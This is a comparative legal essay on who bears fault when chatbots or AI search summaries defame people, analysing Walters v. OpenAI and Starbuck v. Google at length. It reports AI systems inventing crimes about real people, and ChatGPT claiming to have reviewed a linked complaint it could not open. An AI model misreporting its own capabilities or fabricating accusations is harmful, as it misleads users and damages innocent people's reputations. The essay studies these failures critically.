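# Who Is at Fault When a Chatbot Defames Someone: The United States, England, France and Germany Compared

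## Defamation, fault and statements that no person wrote

Defamation is a statement made to someone other than its subject that damages the subject's reputation. Libel is written defamation. Since 2023 people and companies have gone to court over libels that no person wrote, generated by chatbots or AI search summaries. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a First Nation north of Halifax, Nova Scotia, confronted MacIsaac with a Google summary that falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, and cancelled his concert.

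MacIsaac later learned that the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Google apologised, by his account in Leader Spirit. He sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million but dropped the suit in July 2026, as Powless reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), so no court decided who, if anyone, was at fault. Presumably nobody at Google wrote the sentence, saw it before it was published or bore MacIsaac any ill will.

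*Libel by Chatbot* (Browning, 2026) points out that defamation law presupposes a human speaker with a human state of mind. That makes it awkward to apply to statements that no person wrote. The problem predates chatbots. Browning mentions a Japanese court that ruled for a businessman after Google's autocomplete followed his name with crimes he had not committed. But autocomplete adds a word or two, while a chatbot can make up a criminal charge, a trial and a sentence. American, English, French and German law treat such text differently, mostly because their fault requirements differ.

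### What a claim consists of

A defamation claim needs a statement about the claimant (the person who sues, called the plaintiff in the US) that lowers them in other people's eyes. The statement must also be false, reach someone other than the claimant and do harm. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a US law firm's memorandum to clients, gives much the same list for American law and adds fault.

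In defamation law, a statement is published once one person other than its subject has read it. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that he complained to Norway's data protection regulator. On those facts a defamation claim would lack proof of publication, since the only known reader was Holmen. His complaint relied on the accuracy principle in European data protection law (Fortune, 2025), which applies even if no third party has read the statement.

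ChatGPT invented an embezzlement suit against the radio host Mark Walters in a reply to a journalist, and communicating a false statement to one journalist can be enough for publication. According to Quinn Emanuel, this holds only if the company behind the chatbot counts as the speaker. If the speaker is the user who typed the prompt, he has not communicated the statement to anyone else.

The statement must also come across as fact. A reader who knows that chatbots make things up may not take the answer as fact, and AI companies point to their printed warnings when they defend these suits. Harm is often easier to prove, since a loss such as a cancelled concert has a date and a fee. In England, section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to reputation.

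### Grades of fault, and who has to prove it

Fault is the blameworthy state of mind, or the lack of care, that a law requires before it holds someone liable. It has several degrees. Suppose a newspaper prints a report of a fraud trial beside a photograph of the wrong man. If the editor chose the photograph to ruin him, she acted intentionally. If she seriously doubted that it showed the right man and ran it anyway, she acted recklessly. US law includes recklessness under "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and does not refer to ill will. If she never thought to check, and a reasonable editor would have, she was negligent. If she checked everything but the picture agency had mislabelled its file, she would be liable only under a rule that imposes liability for the act of printing, regardless of fault.

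When a language model takes the editor's place, intent largely ceases to apply, because nobody chose the sentence. Actual malice still applies in principle, but Quinn Emanuel finds it implausible that a system predicting words "knew" a statement was false or had doubts about it, so the claimant has to look for a person at the company who did. Negligence is easier to apply, because a court can ask whether people built and ran the machine with reasonable care. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the American law professor Eugene Volokh makes this argument, noting that courts have long allowed defamation claims over human error in designing or operating a machine, even where no human meant to write the words that came out. Volokh also argues that a person who learns that his own online posting is defamatory and leaves it up has in effect adopted it.

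The required grade of fault can depend on who the claimant is. In the United States, a public figure must prove actual malice, a requirement that goes back to the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. A private figure must usually prove only negligence.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An American claimant must prove both falsity and fault. In England the defendant has to prove that the statement was substantially true, which favours the claimant. That advantage may matter less when a chatbot has invented a lawsuit because, as Quinn Emanuel notes, nobody disputes that the statement was false in most AI cases. The burden on fault matters far more, because the evidence of what a company knew, tested and neglected is in its own files, and a claimant who has to prove negligence must obtain it from the company.

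Fault also matters more for some remedies than for others. Damages compensate for harm already done. US courts sometimes presume that harm, so the claimant need not document it, but where the subject is of public concern, even a private figure may have to show actual malice to get presumed damages. Quinn Emanuel therefore expects most people suing over AI output to recover only losses they can prove. An order to stop is meant to keep the falsehood from appearing again, so it matters much less whether anyone was careless in the past.

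### How a model comes to write a false biography

Whether anyone was careless depends partly on why the chatbot produced the false sentence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper written mostly at OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three other chatbots each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

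The explanation begins with pretraining, the stage at which a model adjusts itself to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Some of what it picks up has a pattern, such as spelling and grammar, and there it makes few mistakes. A birthday has no pattern. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones that look equally plausible. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for facts of this arbitrary kind:

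err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, and sr is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, which is typically little after pretraining. For birthdays and a billion examples, the two middle terms total about one percentage point. So if 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get roughly 20 percent or more of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors. This reflects Alan Turing's idea that the share of things you have seen once is a good estimate of how much you have not seen yet.

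Most facts about most people appear in training data once, if at all. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models fabricate more about a thing the rarer it is in that data. *ADAM* (2025), a study of biographical questions, finds that looking up stored facts helps most with lesser-known people and people with similar names. Models are therefore most likely to invent things about private people, who have to prove a lesser degree of fault under American law than public figures do.

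When a chatbot invents a crime for someone rather than a hobby, the reason is probably the subject matter surrounding the person's name, in the question or in the training text. In 2023, Browning recounts, a law professor researching sexual harassment in his own profession consulted ChatGPT, which named another law professor, Jonathan Turley, as accused. It cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist, about a trip to Alaska that never happened, and placed him at a university where he had never taught. The question already implied an accused professor, so the likeliest continuation was a name and a source. James Keene, a former FBI operative by his own description, may be another example. His complaint against Google, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, said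 he was serving a life sentence for three murders. His story became the television series *Black Bird*, so articles that mention him also mention prisons and killers. This explanation is a guess. Even for the Holmen answer, which got his home town and the number of his sons right, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* concluded that the origin was unclear.

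Further training after pretraining should make a model admit ignorance, and often does. But people who rate answers tend to prefer confident ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and a model trained on their ratings becomes more likely to give such answers. The tests developers use to compare models also favor answering over admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. One answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than the other, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

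OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false biographies are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This matters for negligence, since it would be hard to call anyone careless for producing errors that were unavoidable. The 2026 paper tests a crude remedy on four leading models, in which each model answers twice, compares its answers and stays silent if they conflict. This reduced errors, but also the number of correct answers. Lawyers in negligence cases often argue about precautions that work but make the product look worse. Here the argument could help either side, since a chatbot that refuses most questions about people is also less useful to everyone who asks an innocent one.

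### How a search summary merges two companies

A search summary works differently, because the system first fetches web pages and then has a model write an answer from them. This usually helps accuracy, but it adds another way to produce a false statement, which can happen even when every source is accurate.

Suppose two roofing firms in different cities are both called Hartwell, and one has a director with a fraud conviction. A user searches for the other firm. The system fetches pages that match the name, including a news report about the firm with the convicted director, and splits them into short passages. It gives the model a passage that reads "the company's director pleaded guilty in 2019", but not the one containing the headline and city. The model then writes a paragraph about Hartwell that treats "the company" as the firm the user searched for.

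*Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) isolates this failure by giving a model the same retrieved sentences with and without the name of each sentence's subject. Restoring the name raised the share of exactly correct answers by between 5 and 9 percentage points on three sets of questions. A name alone does not distinguish two Hartwells, and for that reason *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for extracting knowledge from models, attaches a short description to each name. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls the general problem entity conflation, and MacIsaac's summary looks like a case of it.

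### Whose state of mind

Since courts would not recognise a state of mind in the model, they must look for fault in the people around it. The developer trained the model and chose what to reward. Developers know a good deal about the kinds of error a model makes, but almost nothing about any particular error. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model whose developers tested it before release for defaming private people and for going along with a lawsuit that did not exist. The model refused or hedged for the vast majority of names and almost always rejected the fictitious lawsuit, except in a language with little training text. The developers released it, reasoning that it did better than other common open models. A claimant's lawyer would argue that they knew of the risk, while their own lawyer would argue that they took reasonable care.

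The operator runs the service that people use and may be a different company from the developer. It decides what warnings to give and what the system may fetch. It also usually receives any notice, meaning a complaint that the system is producing a particular falsehood. After a notice, the operator knows about a specific false statement that the developer could not have known about during training.

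The user who types the prompt may have steered the answer or deliberately sought it. Fault may be easiest to prove against a reader who repeats the answer, Quinn Emanuel suggests, because the record of prompts and answers can show whether that person had reason to doubt the claim. A reader can also be entirely innocent, as the First Nation was when it acted on Google's summary.

### Four points at which fault can matter

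Fault can matter when a court decides whether the defendant published the statement. Someone who merely hosts other people's words is often liable for them only after receiving notice, or not at all. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in the United States, a website is not the publisher of information that somebody else provided, but the section does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Whether that describes an AI company is unsettled. Forrester reports that two German courts have treated AI answers as the platform's own speech.

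Fault can also be part of what the claimant must prove, and American law mostly treats it this way. Both the degree of fault and its timing matter there. Courts typically assess fault at the moment of publication, so if a company ignores a notice, it matters whether the claimant is suing over a publication from before or after that notice.

Elsewhere, fault is considered as part of a defence, and the defendant bears the burden of proof. French law presumes that a defamatory statement was made in bad faith unless the defendant shows good faith, traditionally through a legitimate aim, a lack of personal animosity, prudent wording and serious inquiry. It is unclear what serious inquiry means for a sentence that a chatbot generated in a second. Fault is irrelevant to England's truth defence, however, since a statement made by honest and careful mistake is still untrue.

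Whether fault matters may depend on the remedy. Without proof of fault, a German court can order a "direct disturber", the person whose own conduct causes an unlawful interference, to stop. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports a dispute that falls under this rule, in which Google's summaries falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. A claimant who wants money has to meet further conditions.

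## Walters v. OpenAI: why the court found neither negligence nor actual malice

American claimants have to prove fault, and the radio host Mark Walters was the first to try to do so against an AI company over something a chatbot had made up. He sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled against him without a trial, for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Some of these reasons would defeat almost anyone in his position, while others depend heavily on facts about the one man who read the false answer.

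### What Fred Riehl asked and what he got

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an American gun-rights group, sued Robert Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigations into it. That day Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com and sat on SAF's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint. He wanted a summary of the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the chat logs and sworn testimony to reconstruct what followed. The memorandum is one party's brief, but Walters disputed little of the sequence of events, only how Riehl interpreted it.

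Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new session, pasted only the complaint's web address and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents, which was true of the version he was using. When he entered the address again with no other text, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and produced a summary about an unnamed SAF treasurer and chief financial officer who had embezzled money. Riehl asked again whether it could read the link. ChatGPT said yes and this time named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

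Walters had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years. He hosted two syndicated radio shows about gun rights and had never been SAF's treasurer or financial officer. Riehl asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about him, and it produced one. According to Walters's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), ChatGPT then supplied the complete text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a nonexistent case in which SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, was suing Walters for fraud.

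Riehl looked online for the accusation and found nothing. The case number in ChatGPT's answer belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, some twenty months before SAF sued. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up, crazy, never happened". This took about an hour and a half. When Riehl went back and objected that the answer had nothing to do with the document, ChatGPT still replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters. Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters each entered the original prompts word for word, but the accusation did not appear again.

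Riehl had plenty of warning that ChatGPT's answers could be false. He had twice accepted OpenAI's terms of use, which cautioned that answers might not reflect real people or facts, and a line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He had used the service since January and admitted seeing "flat-out fictional" answers before.

### Two years of procedure

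OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which would have had jurisdiction only if the parties came from different states. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that OpenAI gave up when it learned that proving this would mean disclosing who its employees and investors were. Back in Gwinnett County, it asked Judge Cason to dismiss the suit. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a survey by the law firm Haynes Boone, OpenAI argued that Riehl could not have understood the answer as defamatory, that a chatbot's output is not a publication, and that Walters was a public figure who could not show actual malice. Judge Cason refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, in a one-paragraph order that gave no reasons.

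Sixteen months later she accepted two of those three arguments because the case had reached a later stage. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the claimant's allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a claim. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial on the evidence gathered so far. By then both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath, and the claimant must point to evidence for every element of the claim, but Walters had gathered very little.

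### The rules from Sullivan and Gertz

The fault standards in *Walters* come from two Supreme Court decisions. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a Montgomery city commissioner $500,000 over a civil-rights advertisement that got several facts wrong. The Supreme Court overturned the award, reasoning that if any factual error about an official could cost the speaker a fortune, people would keep quiet even when they were right. An official suing for defamation therefore has to prove actual malice, and later decisions extended the rule to public figures.

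*Sullivan* also dealt with whose knowledge counts. The *Times* had news stories in its files that contradicted the advertisement, but the employees who accepted it had not checked them. The Court held that having the stories on file did not amount to knowing that the advertisement was false. The claimant had to show that the people at the newspaper responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. An AI company is in a rather similar position, since its training data may well contain the truth about the person its model defames.

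The proof must also be "clear and convincing", which is well above the "more likely than not" standard in most civil suits but below what a criminal conviction requires. Georgia judges apply this standard at summary judgment too, asking whether a reasonable jury could find clear and convincing proof of actual malice.

Elmer Gertz, the claimant in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), was a Chicago lawyer whom a right-wing magazine had falsely called a communist. The Court held that he was a private figure. Private people have fewer opportunities to answer back in the media and have not usually sought attention, so states may let them win without proving actual malice, as long as the states require some fault. Georgia requires at least ordinary negligence. Under *Gertz*, a claimant who cannot prove actual malice can recover only for actual injury.

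### Could a reader have taken it as fact?

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Judge Cason held that no one in Riehl's position could have understood ChatGPT's answer that way. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the order, reports that she relied on ChatGPT's reply that it could not open links, its mention of a cutoff date, OpenAI's general disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he knew the answer was false. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that she also held that the answer had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

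Riehl's own belief was less clear. Walters's brief quotes him under oath describing the accusation as "very convincing" and adding, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". His business partner thought it could be true. Riehl testified that he did not know it was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. OpenAI relied on other parts of the same testimony, in which he said he had recognised at once that the answer was wrong. Both accounts can be right, because he knew immediately that this was not the complaint against Ferguson but suspected for a while that ChatGPT had come across a different, real lawsuit that was not yet public. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user would read a summary of one lawsuit as news of another.

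The court's treatment of whether Riehl believed ChatGPT seems to be the weakest part of the ruling. At summary judgment a judge has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that would lose, and Riehl's sworn testimony that he came to suspect his friend looks like a matter for a jury. The timing of the warnings is also a problem for the ruling. On OpenAI's own account, ChatGPT mentioned its cutoff date only after it had accused Walters. When Riehl first saw his friend's name, ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the link and then that it could. He testified that he believed the later answer.

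The disclaimers matter more for future cases, because OpenAI showed them to everyone. It argued that courts give weight to cautionary language, and that someone who has read that a tool makes mistakes about people will not treat what it says about a person as established. Walters replied that the cases OpenAI cited involved opinions, predictions and advice to be careful, such as a comment that an audit "should prove" fraud, whereas ChatGPT had stated flatly that he was accused of embezzlement. He also cited *Smith v. Stewart*, a Georgia decision about a novel, where the court held that labelling a book as fiction does not by itself rule out defamation if readers could reasonably take a passage to be about a real person. He argued that OpenAI was offering a research tool, not fiction.

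Walters has the stronger argument here, at least about general disclaimers. A warning that appears under every answer lowers readers' confidence somewhat but does not help them identify the false answers. An employer who thinks there is a four-in-five chance that an applicant embezzled money will still hire somebody else. The best counterargument is that readers are warned to check answers and can do so easily, as Riehl did. A Munich court has since had to address the same argument about readers of Google's search summaries.

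### Negligence

Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on what it did before Riehl logged in, so his scepticism is irrelevant to that question. Georgia courts compare a publisher with others who have the skill and experience normal in its profession. The profession largely sets the standard, and a claimant normally needs an expert to describe it.

OpenAI had an expert, Christopher Jules White. His report described the company as a leader in reducing errors by training its models on enormous amounts of text and then on people's ratings of their answers. He wrote that all the major language models sometimes make things up, and that it is "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" in which one might do so. He also wrote that OpenAI could not check each answer before the user saw it, because the model writes in close to real time and holding its answers back for review would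 destroy most of its usefulness. White also discussed the warnings.

Walters produced no expert and did not rebut this one. His brief states that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although a section of OpenAI's brief does deny it. Otherwise he relied only on the general rule that negligence is a question for a jury. At the hearing, his lawyer, John Monroe, argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public" that makes up false statements about people at random, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

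Judge Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. She wrote that under Walters's theory, an AI developer would be liable for any false output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". That would be strict liability, or liability without fault. Georgia's negligence standard does not allow it, and *Gertz* bars Georgia from adopting it for a case like this one.

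She was surely right about that. Every newspaper knows that it will print something false this year, but that does not make it careless about each article. A known error rate can still be half of a negligence case, though. A car maker is not negligent for selling cars just because it knows that a few brakes will fail, but it may well be negligent if the brakes fail often and a cheap part would have prevented most of the failures. Walters proved the risk but offered no evidence of a comparable fix that OpenAI could have made.

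Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that a friend-of-the-court brief from TLPC, a technology law clinic, proposed filling that gap by asking the claimant to identify a "reasonable alternative design", a design decision that would have prevented the false output. TLPC argued that this would let a court find liability without endangering the constitutional requirement of fault.

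When Riehl first entered the link, ChatGPT correctly replied that it could not open it. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT claimed to have reviewed the document, though nothing had changed. An obvious precaution to consider was making ChatGPT repeat its refusal, for instance by having ordinary software recognise a bare web address and return a fixed message. An engineer could have testified about whether OpenAI could have done this and what it would have cost. It would have been a much narrower precaution than making the model refuse whenever it is unsure, and few people would have missed the answers it blocked. Nothing in either side's brief suggests that anyone raised the question.

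Goldman's blog raises a different worry about how the court measured care. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while a smaller company might not. Outside publishing, American courts have long refused to treat an industry's habits as conclusive proof of reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did without them. It is hard to predict whether a Georgia court would apply that reasoning to chatbots, since the state's defamation cases defer so much to professional custom.

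### Was Walters a public figure?

Proving negligence would not have been enough for Walters, because Judge Cason also found that he was at least a limited-purpose public figure. Such a person has entered a particular public controversy and must prove actual malice for statements connected with it. To decide whether a claimant is one, Georgia courts identify the controversy, examine the claimant's part in it and ask whether the statement is relevant to that part.

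Whether Walters was a public figure depends largely on how broadly a court describes the controversy. OpenAI described it as the advocacy work of gun-rights organisations. Under that description his status was hard to dispute, since he bills himself as "the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights" and admitted that his show draws 1.2 million listeners for each fifteen-minute segment. Walters answered that the false statement was about embezzlement at SAF, which nobody was debating because there had been none. He pointed out that the Enron scandal was a controversy about fraud, not energy, even though Enron was an energy company. He also cited a Georgia ruling that a defendant cannot invent a controversy and then use it to turn the claimant into a public figure.

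The judge sided with OpenAI. There is a decent argument for this, because whether an advocate steals from his cause affects how far the public should trust him, and Georgia courts consider that relevant. But chatbots usually base invented accusations on what the person is known for. If courts define controversies as broadly as this one did, activists and broadcasters will nearly always have to prove actual malice when a chatbot invents an accusation against them.

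### Why general knowledge was not knowledge of this answer

To decide whether there was actual malice, Georgia courts look at what the writer knew at the time of writing, particularly whether the writer was aware that the statement was probably false. Walters thought OpenAI was about as aware as a defendant could be, because it told every user that its answers were unreliable and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". His brief compares the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…", and argues that libel law would look very different if a few disclaimers were enough to escape it.

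*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the court's finding that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. Walters had to show that OpenAI had this awareness about "the specific challenged output itself", not just that it knew mistakes happen.

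Actual malice concerns the particular answer at issue, and a chatbot's maker can know that some answers will be false without believing that this one is. Suppose that five in every hundred of a chatbot's answers contain a falsehood. Its maker can be certain that it will publish false statements tomorrow, but any one of tomorrow's answers, picked at random, is probably true.

This reasoning gets weaker as the category gets narrower. A summary of a document the model cannot open is a guess that will be right only by luck. If Walters had shown that particular people at OpenAI knew this version of ChatGPT often gave made-up summaries of links it could not open, he would have come much closer to proving awareness of probable falsity, even though none of them had seen the answer about him. There is no sign that he looked for such evidence.

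The comparison with a gossip is better than the court's ruling might suggest, but it works against only part of OpenAI's defence. A gossip who says "I don't know if this is true" has heard the particular rumour she is passing on, so she is admitting that she doubts it, which helps to prove recklessness. OpenAI's warnings were not about any particular story, and nobody there had heard this one. Judge Cason could therefore count them in the company's favour, as evidence that it had tried to keep people from being misled. The comparison does undermine the idea that a disclaimer stops listeners from taking an accusation seriously, because everybody knows that people take gossip seriously even when it comes with one.

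OpenAI also argued, relying on *Sullivan*, that Walters had to name the individuals who acted with actual malice, and that he could not because nobody had written or reviewed the answer. Walters replied that human hands touched everything in a newspaper in 1964, when *Sullivan* was decided, whereas OpenAI was claiming that it could release a machine that fabricates accusations and be safe from suit "because no person is involved". This is hard to answer as a complaint about policy, since a company can gain protection by taking people out of the process. But it does not show that Walters met the test. People did decide to release ChatGPT, and a claimant could try to prove what they knew at the time. Walters offered Altman's remark and the warnings, but both show only the kind of general knowledge that the court had found insufficient.

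Walters's last argument was that OpenAI's witness would not confirm that the company had done anything to stop the accusation from recurring. This could not help him, because he was suing over an answer from 3 May 2023, and OpenAI first heard of it when he sued in June.

### Damages

Walters admitted under oath that the answer had not harmed him. He had told friends that the lawsuit brought "massive publicity", and he agreed that all coverage is good coverage for someone in his line of work. His admission left him with only punitive damages and presumed damages, which a claimant can seek when a statement accuses him of a crime.

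The judge held that Walters's testimony that he had lost nothing rebutted any presumption of harm. She also held that he would need to show actual malice to recover presumed damages, because the subject was of public concern. Walters had tried to avoid this requirement by citing *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without actual malice for a false credit report sent to five subscribers. The false statement about him had gone to one person. The comparison is reasonable and might help a private person with no part in public debate, but it could not overcome his testimony.

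Punitive damages also failed because Georgia requires a claimant to ask for a correction before suing, and Walters had not. The court rejected his argument that asking would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and there is no obvious way to retract something said in a private chat. On his blog, Goldman is scathing about this part of the case and argues that Walters should have dropped it as soon as he admitted he had suffered no damage.

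### If the reader had believed it

Suppose that ChatGPT makes the same accusation about the bookkeeper of a small charity, and that a board member believes it and ends her contract. She is not a public figure, so she needs to prove only negligence. She has lost her salary, so she does not need presumed damages and can recover under *Gertz* without proving actual malice. If the chatbot searches the web, as chatbots now routinely do, OpenAI also cannot cite a missing internet connection or an old cutoff date as a reason to disbelieve the answer.

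The bookkeeper would still have to overcome the general disclaimer, though without the other red flags. The court did not say whether a disclaimer alone would be enough to defeat a claim, and Goldman notes on his blog that if it were, lawsuits of this kind would be finished. She would also have to prove negligence, and there she would be no better off than Walters unless she hired an expert and found out what OpenAI could have done differently. OpenAI also argued in a footnote that erroneous software output is not a publication under Georgia law. The court did not adopt that argument, but she would have to answer it.

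AEI's commentary defends the outcome, arguing that it gives AI companies reason to warn users and reduce errors, and gives journalists reason to check before they print. If a newspaper does repeat the falsehood, the victim can sue the newspaper and has a better chance of winning. But when no one prints it, as with the bookkeeper, the victim can sue only the AI company and perhaps the board member, who may have told no one else.

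### What the order is worth elsewhere

The ruling was the first of its kind, but a trial court's order binds only the parties. Another judge in the same courthouse could decide the next case differently, even though Wilson Sonsini (2025), one of the law firms that represented OpenAI, calls the ruling "precedent-setting". Courts elsewhere may still find it persuasive, especially on actual malice, where it applies Supreme Court doctrine that governs every state. The other parts are likely to be less persuasive, because the negligence ruling reflects Georgia's professional standard and a claimant who brought no evidence, and the ruling on how readers would understand the answer is tied closely to Riehl.

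After the ruling Monroe told Law.com that he and Walters were "considering our options". It seems that Walters did not appeal and that no higher court has reviewed Judge Cason's reasoning. The appeal reported in Law360's *Man Allegedly Defamed By ChatGPT Appeals Attorney Fee Ruling* (2023) was an earlier one, over the legal costs that Walters wanted from OpenAI for the abandoned move to federal court. A trial court in another state has since let a comparable claim go further. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused in July 2026 to dismiss a suit whose claimant, unlike Walters, had complained to the company first.

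## Starbuck v. Google: what a company knows after it has been warned

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist from Tennessee who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 after complaining to it for almost two years that its chatbots were inventing things about him. He had sued Meta over a similar falsehood six months earlier. Like Walters, he has to prove actual malice. Walters could point only to OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes, whereas Starbuck can point to his own complaints about what Google's chatbots said about him. His case therefore raises the question of what a company knows about a chatbot's next answer after someone has told it about the earlier ones.

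### Two years of complaints

According to Starbuck's complaint to the Delaware Superior Court, he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's first public chatbot, was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Bard cited articles, videos and books that did not exist and, when asked, wrote arguments for executing Starbuck. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asked for a retraction. A Google employee who had tested Bard early and knew two of its engineers contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details.

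In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini. Two weeks later Starbuck posted again and also tagged Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Bard, who then began following his account. On 24 February the employee wrote to Starbuck that she had tried to help and had resigned the day before. Starbuck's lawyers sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receipt.

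The suit concerns 22 statements dated after those letters, from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Most of the August statements came from Gemma, a chatbot built on a smaller Google model, and most of the later ones came from Gemini. The 22 statements include false claims that at least eight women had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, that he had a 2001 conviction for assault and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four put him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He says he was in Tennessee that day and has no criminal record, and Google does not contend that any of the 22 is true.

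The Bard answers are only background, because Google had retired Bard eighteen months before the first of the 22 statements at issue. But Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) treats the Bard answers as the statements at issue, and ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports a Google spokesperson's comment that most of the allegations related to Bard errors the company had addressed in 2023.

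### What the judge had to decide

On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit, but she did not find Google liable. As in Georgia, the court treats the allegations as true at this stage. Delaware judges also draw every reasonable inference in the claimant's favour and let the case continue if it is "reasonably conceivable" that he could win. Adams took this to mean that success need only be possible, not probable. Federal courts apply a somewhat stricter test, requiring the claim to be plausible on the facts alleged.

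Google argued that defamation suits should face a higher hurdle because the cost of defending them deters people from speaking. Adams traced that idea through the Delaware cases Google cited and found that it came from federal courts. Google also argued that Starbuck had to plead actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, but that standard applies later, when he has to prove malice. At this stage, Delaware's rules let a claimant allege malice in general terms.

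The choice of court probably helped Starbuck a great deal. Volokh and another law professor, Jane Bambauer, discussed the ruling in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) and considered Delaware's pleading rules unusually permissive. A federal judge might have wanted to know what the letters contained before letting the suit continue. Even so, surviving the motion matters a lot to Starbuck because his case depends on Google's files, and he can now demand its emails and question its staff under oath.

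### Warned, then repeated

The best of Starbuck's three arguments for actual malice is that Google received warnings and did nothing. Adams described one version of events that Starbuck might be able to prove. In that version, the letters identified the same accusations as the 22 statements and reached the people who police the output of Google's AI, and those people could have acted but did not.

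Neither side had shown Adams the letters. Google argued that the claim failed because Starbuck had not specified what they contained. Adams pointed out that Google had not produced them either and was asking her to assume the worst about them. Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but she found no authority that required him to. His complaint does offer a partial answer, because he alleges that other companies' chatbots called the accusations false and would not repeat them. Walters had offered no such comparison.

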